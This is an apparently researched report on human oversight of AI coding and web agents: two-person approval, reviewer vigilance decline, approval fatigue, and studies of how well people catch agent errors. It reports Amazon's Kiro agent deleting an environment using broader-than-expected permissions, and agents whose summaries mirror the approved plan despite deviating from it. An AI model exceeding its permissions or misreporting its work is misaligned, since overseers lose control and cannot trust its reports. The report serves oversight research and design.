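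Agents create a new loophole in review by a second person. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to change the code, and the agent submits the change under its own name. If the software treats the agent as the author, it may accept the engineer as an independent reviewer of work she ordered. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) warns that, once a project approves an agent, the agent can typically write, delete and push changes without prior review. GitLab recommends tying each agent's identity to the person who requested the work. The software could then refuse to count that person's approval.

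An outage at Amazon shows another way around the rule. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* cites a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage of one Amazon Web Services system in December 2025. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. It normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Employees said the engineers involved had not needed the usual second approval, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

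Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames a misconfigured role and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Still, the safeguards it added include mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

On either account, the agent could make the change with one person's access. A company that wants two approvals should therefore make the production system reject any change that lacks them, whether a person or software sends it. The incident is weaker evidence about what a second person would have noticed, because no second person reviewed the deletion.

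Amazon's shopping business later moved towards a similar rule, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). A briefing note for a meeting in March had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of outages. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) cited a CNBC report that the reference to AI had been removed from the note before the meeting. Because AI's role in these outages is disputed, they are poor evidence that AI-assisted changes need more review than other changes.

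Many products built for agents still require approval from only one person. In a joint design by IBM, Yubico and Auth0, the software sends a high-risk request to an authorised decision-maker through a separate channel and requires cryptographic proof of the approval. This makes it harder for an attacker to impersonate the decision-maker, but it doesn't protect against the decision-maker's own mistakes.

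### Cost, delay and diffused responsibility

A second check takes more staff time, so critics can reasonably object to using two skilled people where one would do. Supporters answer that few steps need it. The Department of Energy says plants need not verify every operation. A component may be exempt if a wrong position would not affect the system's performance, or if an operator would know about the error immediately. The operations supervisor should approve these exemptions. An indicator light alone does not justify one. Similarly, an agent's message that a backup is complete should not exempt the backup from a check.

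A second check is easy to justify for the deletion. Suppose the second person needs ten minutes and stops half of the harmful deletions the first approved. If a wrongful deletion destroys 500 hours of work, as in the earlier example, the second check saves time on average when more than one in 1,500 approved deletions is harmful. It could never save time on average for a faulty copy that takes ten minutes to redo. As before, the figures are invented.

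A small company may have only one person who understands its database. It could hire an outside specialist to check the few irreversible steps, just as Article 14(5) allows the two people to come from different organisations. If it can't find anyone competent, it would do better to keep the old tables for another month than to ask an unqualified colleague to approve deleting them.

Delay matters less for software than it might seem. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an approval step that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. Its example uses one approver and a seven-day time limit, but a developer could require a second approval in the same way. Delay matters more at the switch to the new tables, because the service stays read-only until the switch is made. The Department of Energy recommends holding a briefing beforehand to settle who will verify the work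 and how, so the company could schedule both people before it makes the service read-only.

Some emergencies won't allow even that. The company could let one person take specified actions that limit damage and are easy to reverse, such as stopping the agent, and have a second person verify the result afterwards. It shouldn't extend this exception to deletion, or the agent's user could avoid the second check by calling a full disk an emergency.

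The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. The first person may approve carelessly because a second will check, while the second assumes the first has already checked. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by a technology executive, argues that approval can become a ritual, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Adding another approver could make both problems worse.

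Supporters would give the two people different responsibilities. In the migration, the plan's owner is responsible for the decision to change the order, and the second person is responsible for her own account of what the deletion would destroy. She has to write that account before she sees the owner's decision, so she can't simply copy the decision. An investigator can later compare the decision and the account with the state on the screen, which makes it easier to establish who overlooked what. The second person may still write a careless account if she has never seen a bad request.

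## How far human checking declines with repetition and time

A reviewer who has never seen a bad request has little reason to expect one, and may approve the next prompt without reading it carefully. People often call this fatigue, a word that covers at least four problems. The reviewer may become less alert during a long watch (the vigilance decrement), check the agent less because it has usually been right (automation complacency), approve prompts out of habit, or miss a dangerous request because such requests are rare. A break should help a reviewer who has lost alertness, but it may do little for one who trusts the agent too much.

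### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The most direct evidence about approval prompts comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced the change to auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

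The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
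| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The decline is steep, but by a rough estimate it explains only 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If all the testers had refused commands at the early rate, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. Human review would still be a weak check even if a company kept its reviewers as alert as these testers were at the start.

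The testers may have had less reason to be careful than an engineer at work, because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Some may also have lacked the knowledge to judge a command, however alert they were. They are called professional testers in Anthropic's text but developers in the caption of the chart that Willison describes. But people may take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, so the catch rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

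The evidence of decline has further weaknesses. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in this group. If there were 200, a 5% refusal rate would mean ten refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

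The design also doesn't separate tiredness from habit, because time at work and the number of prompts rose together. A better test would have one group answer 50 prompts in 20 minutes, a second answer 50 over two hours, and a third answer only five over two hours, with the same command planted at the end for each group. The two groups that worked for two hours would do equally badly if time caused the decline, while the two that answered 50 prompts would do equally badly if the number of prompts caused it.

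Anthropic sells the classifier that did better in this comparison, so an independent replication would carry more weight. These doubts probably don't account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but that gap applies only to clearly dangerous commands. The classifier did far worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote.

### Watching for a brief signal

In the Second World War, trained British observers used airborne radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second around a plain white surface. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times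 in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements.

Participants missed many more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the two-hour session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes and declined more slowly afterwards. Many later studies of various tasks found that at least half of the eventual loss came in the first 15 minutes.

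Mackworth's finding doesn't transfer easily to approval prompts, because the pointer's skip was over in a moment, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, in his 1971 summary of the field, expected no fall in detection for signals that stay in view. Mackworth's result is better evidence about someone who watches an agent's browser live, because a harmful click may be over before she notices it.

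Researchers also disagree about what declines. A person can miss a target because she has become worse at telling targets from harmless events, or because she now wants stronger evidence before she reports one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from harmless events, as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts each rate into a position on a standard normal curve. The theory calls the amount of evidence a person demands her criterion.

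If Anthropic's testers began by refusing 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones (the false alarm rates here are invented), their d′ would be 0.93. If late in a session they refused 5% of dangerous commands and 0.5% of harmless ones, d′ would still be 0.93, meaning they could tell the two apart as well as before but had become reluctant to refuse anything. If they still refused 3% of harmless commands, d′ would have dropped to 0.24, meaning they could hardly tell the two apart. Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the testers, so its results fit either account.

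Laboratory studies have not fully settled whether people miss more signals as a watch goes on because their sensitivity falls or because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues combined 42 studies and found lower sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions.

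Thomson and colleagues replied that much of this loss may be an artefact. Many of the tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. When people become more cautious, their catch rate falls but their false alarm rate has no room to fall, so d′ drops although their ability hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. One group also saw occasional words for other creatures, which led to more false alarms. That group's responses to the targets and to these near misses showed that people had become more cautious but no worse at telling the two apart.

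Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think Thomson and colleagues go too far in dismissing lost sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews newer studies, which give more support to a stricter criterion and to lapses, moments when the person isn't attending at all. If that is right, a reviewer late in her shift may benefit less from a clearer screen than from something that brings her attention back or changes what she expects to find.

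### Trusting an agent that is usually right

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Participants handled several simulated flight tasks at once, with one of the tasks automated, and had to notice when the automation failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

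Developers who use coding agents are usually in the first situation, because they answer prompts in the middle of other work. A company could instead assign a reviewer who has no other tasks, which on this evidence should reduce complacency. But most of Mackworth's participants also had only one thing to watch, and their performance still fell, so a dedicated reviewer would also need short shifts for live monitoring.

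*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more failures when the automation failed more often, but still did worse than people who performed the task by hand. The paper also reports complacency in both experts and novices, so a company can't rely on experience to prevent it.

Operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. Today's agents fail far more often, but an agent can be very reliable at one kind of action and poor at another. An engineer who has watched 60 correct copy commands may also trust the agent's deletion command, although copying tables correctly is little evidence that the agent knows when to delete them.

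Complacency is closely related to automation bias. A complacent engineer doesn't open the execution history, while an engineer with automation bias accepts the agent's message that the backup is complete as proof instead of looking for evidence. Both engineers put too much trust in a machine that has usually been right, and one person can easily make both mistakes. But the remedies are somewhat different. A prompt that displays the history may be enough for the first engineer, while the second needs evidence that the agent didn't write, such as row counts from the restored copy.

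Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. This can further weaken human checking, because approval prompts nearly always begin with the agent's proposed action.

### Approving by habit

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. A person who repeatedly sees approval prompts pays less attention to them but keeps clicking, so she can approve a command that she would have recognised as dangerous if she had read it.

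The Sustained Attention to Response Task, a laboratory test, is fairly close to checking an agent's long sequence of small actions. The person sees single digits at a fixed pace and presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Klein and Feltmate report that people who made more errors on this task also had more everyday lapses of attention, according to themselves or a relative.

Bedi, Russell and Helton objected in 2024 that the digits are too easy to tell apart for a good test of vigilance, and they linked the errors to a bias towards pressing the key. Their objection makes the task more relevant to approval prompts, because people who can tell a 3 from a 7 sometimes press the key anyway, just as an engineer who knows exactly what a deletion command does may still click "approve". The comparison is limited because the digits arrive at a fixed pace, while a prompt waits for an answer.

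Evidence from people who use coding agents is more limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite early studies in which users relied mainly on fast, automatic judgement. They also cite research suggesting that people don't easily switch to slower reasoning in the middle of a task, and quote one complaint that approving an agent's steps is "stultifying".

Many Claude Code users have set it to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as one that allows any Python script. Sixty-two percent of users had at some time bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

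These figures are good evidence that people dislike the prompts but weaker evidence of habit, because writing a rule is a deliberate act. An engineer may decide, after some thought, that she would rather trust the agent with Python than answer 200 questions a day about scripts she has no time to read. That one decision removes most of her oversight, and paying closer attention would not restore it.

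### Learning that bad requests are rare

In OpenAI's example, auto-review denied only about one in a hundred requests. A person who reviewed them all and denied the same ones would have some reason to presume that the next request was acceptable.

In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun tested how the rarity of targets affects detection. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six disks and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. A larger disk appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows, depending on the condition. As Klein and Feltmate recount, when targets were common, people caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms, because they were readier to report a target. As the session went on, they grew a little more cautious about reporting one, especially when targets were rare, while their ability to tell the disks apart stayed the same.

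A later analysis of 30 published studies suggested that learning how rare targets are is a major part of the vigilance decrement. People tend to start an experiment expecting too many targets. As they adjust, they report fewer, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of real targets. They then catch fewer targets, even if they are no more tired than when they began.

The decline among Anthropic's testers has another possible explanation. By the fiftieth harmless prompt, a tester had good evidence that the prompts in this study were harmless, and could reasonably have become more willing to approve the next one. This could happen even to a well-rested person who answers prompts slowly.

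The lesson is sensible for most requests, because refusing a sound copy command wastes time and a faulty copy is easy to redo. But the reviewer applies what she has learned about the average request to every request. In the migration, she may see 60 copy commands and 120 checksums before the first deletion, so nearly everything she has learned comes from actions that could do little harm.

### What approval rates can show

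Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that this high rate means many people are approving by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests should have been refused. The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each receive 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | Approval rate |
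|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |
| Careful, but sometimes too cautious | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random without reading | 0.3 of 10 on average | 29.7 of 990 on average | 97% |

Two of these reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches every harmful request and the other almost none. The 1,053-tester experiment is much better evidence of poor checking than an approval rate is, because the researchers knew which command each tester should have refused.

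Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, compared with 39% of plans. A plan usually describes the whole task, and users see it before work begins, while a permission prompt interrupts them partway through to request approval for one command. These differences could explain why people engage more with plans, which would support directing more human attention to them.

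But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach or forgot to mention a requirement. If 39% of plans needed changes and only 3% of commands did, equally careful review of both would produce these rejection rates. The 39% also comes from ordinary use, without planted errors, so it doesn't measure the share of errors that users catch. In the migration, the company might reject the first plan because it would take the service offline at a busy hour, then accept a second one that doesn't require a test restore before the deletion.

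### Breaks, rotation and planted commands

Experiments on watching strongly support taking breaks. According to Shalev, a half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored the performance of Mackworth's participants. Much shorter pauses may also help. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a similar clock while pressing buttons in response to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer of the clock's signals and reacted more slowly to the lights as time passed. With a 30-second interruption every five minutes, both changes were much smaller.

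Telling people to concentrate seems to help less than giving them a break. Mackworth warned some participants that a simulated aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but the warning had no effect. Others received a telephone message encouraging them to try harder. Their performance rose sharply when the call came, although waiting for it had lowered their performance overall. Klein and Feltmate treat the call as a helpful interruption and say that urging people to be attentive made no difference. On this evidence, a banner asking reviewers to take care is a poor substitute for a break.

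Two reviewers could also alternate every half hour, so that each gets the break that Mackworth tested. But the clock experiment doesn't show whether a person recovers if she spends the break on other demanding work. Changing reviewers also loses knowledge of the run. An engineer who takes over just before the deletion won't have seen whether the test restore succeeded, so the outgoing reviewer or the software has to tell her.

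Reducing the number of harmless prompts should help too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect targets less accurately and more slowly when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of targets stays the same. A company that lets software decide on the 60 copy commands would spare the engineer some work and might also improve her judgement of the remaining requests.

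A break can at best restore a reviewer's starting catch rate, which was about 17% for Anthropic's testers. Planted test items are meant to raise that rate. For example, airport X-ray machines can insert a fake weapon into the image of a real bag, then show the screener whether she caught it. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose for agents could work the same way if the software showed the reviewer whether she caught each one.

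Mackworth found that giving participants feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Reviewers of agents rarely get such feedback in ordinary work, because a wrongly approved action often does no visible harm. Planted bad requests can provide it, and they also make targets less rare. In several studies, people who had trained with frequent targets later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, regardless of how often targets appeared in the later test. A company could therefore plant many bad requests during training and fewer in daily work.

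If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, the company would have to add about 20 planted harmful requests to every 1,000 real ones to reach 2%, the lowest rate that Baddeley and Colquhoun tested. Their results also suggest that adding these would lead to more false alarms, because people raise more of them when they expect more targets. And 20 planted requests give only a rough measure of a reviewer's skill. If she catches ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

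The planted requests have to resemble the real dangers, or the reviewer will learn to recognise the tests instead. Practice works best when a danger always looks the same. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognise certain targets almost automatically, and these people showed no decline during a long watch. An engineer could probably learn in much the same way to notice a command that erases a whole folder. Learning to notice the early deletion in the migration would be much harder, because nothing in that command shows that it is dangerous.

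## Whether people find errors in long records of actions

The run's record would show that the deletion came too early, because no successful test restore appears before it. A reviewer would still have to notice that the successful restore is missing among several hundred other actions.

The record of a failed run often contains the evidence a reviewer needs to find the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found that 72% contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. People might do better, but the study also found that the step they pick as decisive often comes after the wrong belief entered the run. In a database migration, for example, a reviewer might blame a lost table on the step that deleted it, although the error began when the agent made an incomplete list of tables.

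### Reading the full record

Most steps in a record are of little use to a reviewer. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a person would need to verify the answer. An average run had 12.3 steps, and only 3.1 of them (25%) counted as evidence. The rest included scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Marking all 1,177 steps took about 20 hours, or about a minute per step. At that pace, a migration with 300 actions would take five hours to review.

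*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with the action guard. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents. In the first study, participants used the ordinary display, which lists the plan, every action with its screenshots, and a summary of each group of actions. They ran three tasks at the same time, as people with several agents might.

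One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them found the right answer. On a task to collect recipes, five of ten attempts failed. On a simpler task, ordering a pizza, only one of nine failed. In that attempt, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

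These figures measure how often the person and the agent failed together, not how often people noticed errors. Someone could notice an error but be unable to fix it, or decide that it didn't matter. Participants did complain that the record was long and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was doing but chose not to check. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

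### What a summary leaves out

Reviewers could read a summary instead of a long record, and most agents already write one when they finish. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the summary recovered about a fifth of the types of action in the log. Summaries of sessions that later needed human correction covered no less of the log than the others, so reviewers can't use low coverage to identify sessions that need correction.

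The first figure makes summaries look worse than they are, both because a good summary should omit most actions and because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. If the migration agent truthfully wrote that it had copied all 60 tables, that sentence would count as covering only one of the 60 copy commands.

More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. An agent that skipped the test restore might therefore write a report much like the approved seven steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how often the summaries were false, because the language model they used to judge the claims was too lenient. In a sample checked by hand, it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader found unsupported.

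In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary they made by hand. Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
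| Citation | A short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best on wrong answers, but the percentages imply only 23 judgements per display, of which 15 were correct with the specification and nine with the flowchart. Each display also had its own tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier.

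The participants' explanations are more useful than the ranking. Half of the participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The mistake is natural because an agent can visit the right website, search in a sensible order and still misread a price. A flowchart of the migration would have the same weakness, since it would show the agent copying the tables, comparing checksums and switching the service in the right order, but not that one table was never on the list.

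Some participants found the specification hard to follow because it left out the steps of the run entirely, and they went back to the full record more often with it than with the other two displays.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked the specification to the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant action and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

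The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread of the data:

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average with the new display, M₀ is the average with the ordinary one, and s is their pooled standard deviation. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

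For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, and multiplying that by a J of 0.97 gives −0.65. The minus sign means the new display was faster. For comparisons across all the answers, the researchers used a version of the formula for paired data.

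| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

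The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48, from 35 correct with the ordinary display to 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came from the right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one. So there is no sign that the new display helped participants find errors they would otherwise have missed. But with only 24 wrong answers per display, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

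The rise in confidence is the most troubling result, because a reviewer who is unsure may look again or ask a colleague. The result is also uncertain, since it compares 11 missed errors with 11 others, the interval barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats several judgements by one person as if they came from different people.

A plausible explanation for this result is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent's record listed as met, even when the record was wrong. Someone who sees a column of ticks has less reason to open the screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed. They also suggest that accuracy may have been similar because participants could use the web freely and often redid the task themselves.

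*HANSEL* instead gives the reviewer working copies of the web pages the agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent searched the wrong city, the reviewer can correct the search and see what changes. In a test with 14 participants, this reduced the time and effort spent on tasks they completed correctly, so the gain was again in speed. The software that chooses the pages missed about one in seven of those that human readers had marked as evidence.

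### Active checking that misses the defect

People can miss errors even when they are not idle. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 participants to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible failure that made the supplied tests fail with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

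They readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The table shows how far their checking got.

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
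| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 fixed in other ways |

The largest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. One task was to total a gym member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. An example without a refund would never reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

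Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they had missed the silent defect. Only one of 12 participants fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one booking, yet the group's average confidence on that task was 4.1, compared with 4.5 where nine of 12 succeeded.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more informative. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other generally rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8. They must have spent some of that time repairing the defect, so we can't conclude that five more minutes of review would have caught the defects they missed.

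After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, although they were no more likely to do extra checks and their confidence hardly changed. Their checks seem to have become better targeted, which offers some support for using planted errors to give reviewers feedback, though practice may also explain part of the gain.

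Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, the results suggest that a company should choose a database engineer to review the migration over someone whose only relevant experience is using agents every day.

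This study tested whether people could check a short program, not a trajectory of several hundred actions. Dissanayake and colleagues also designed the defects themselves, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The 39% is therefore an average over these six defects and is weak evidence of the catch rate for others.

### Telling the reviewer what an action would complete

A reviewer may do better if software connects the relevant actions for her. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

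| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool and arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

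In the invoice example, according to the statement on the fourth screen, the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether this breaks the user's instructions, and she can open the events that the statement is based on.

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. This supports the advice to include the execution history in an approval prompt, which adds about 22 seconds to each decision. People became more willing to refuse, but they also became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, with a d′ of about 1.3 for the first screen and about 1.6 for the third.

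It's less clear that the statement of consequences helped further. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with it and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The best guess is a useful gain, but the data are also compatible with no gain. A study would need roughly 450 unsafe requests per screen, nearly four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. It would need more if each person's decisions tend to be similar.

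The researchers also did not preregister the study, and they describe their analyses as exploratory. Preregistering means publishing the planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose, even unintentionally, the comparison that looks best.

The statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others before reaching the attachment. The early deletion might be easier to explain, since a reviewer would need to know only that the old tables are the last verified copy and that no one has shown that the backup works.

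The statements shown to the volunteers were correct, but in practice the monitor that writes them misses some violations. A confidently worded but incomplete statement could mislead a reviewer in the same way as the green ticks. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and propose a further study with deliberately wrong statements.

The results are also less informative about ordinary work because a high share of the requests were unsafe. In ordinary work, reviewers would probably learn that unsafe requests are rare and approve more requests, both safe and unsafe.

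### Looking where the agent looks

An agent's record shows what the agent attended to, so a reviewer who follows it may overlook whatever the agent overlooked. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference, studied this with websites designed to manipulate their visitors, for example through a box already ticked to share personal data. The 22 participants each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. While watching, they could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task. They didn't know the study was about manipulation.

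Oversight appeared to help with several designs. People who worked alone avoided the harmful default setting 33% of the time, compared with 80% for those who watched Operator. The paper reports improvement on 14 of the 16 designs, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so one person can change it by about nine points.

The agent may be responsible for much of the participants' success. In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants overseeing it avoided those 11 between 91% and 100% of the time, which they could have done by letting the recording run. They avoided the other five between 25% and 82% of the time. That was still better than people working alone on four of the five, but it means that many participants approved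 the manipulative choice when the agent asked for their decision. This comparison assumes that Operator behaved the same way in the recordings as in the earlier test.

Interviews suggest why participants missed things. Several had looked only at the item or tab the agent chose, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight described switching between its written plan and the browser. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone, a small difference for a study of this size.

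*Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 participants on deception through an agent, also found that people become too absorbed in the task to notice a threat. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and evidence that is easy to check.

### A better record for the migration

These studies give the company some reason to change what the engineer sees before the deletion. The screen could list the seven approved steps beside the evidence for each that software, rather than the agent, had collected. The entry for the test restore would then read "no result found", which is easier to notice than a missing step in a long log. The screen should also show what could make the evidence misleading, such as the agent having written the list of tables used for both the copy and the checksums. Each entry should link to the full record so she can check it without searching.

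She could also decide what to look for before opening the record. The participants who found silent defects usually did so by testing a particular requirement, and looking for a successful restore of every table is a much better test than asking whether the run looks sensible.

No one has shown that such a screen would work for a run as long as the migration. The tasks that Hossain's volunteers reviewed had at most 12 steps, and the web runs averaged about 12. In Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, people missed nearly half of the wrong answers even though they had a few minutes for each run and were told to judge it. An engineer with several hundred actions to review and other work waiting may well miss more.

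## Whether a second check adds protection

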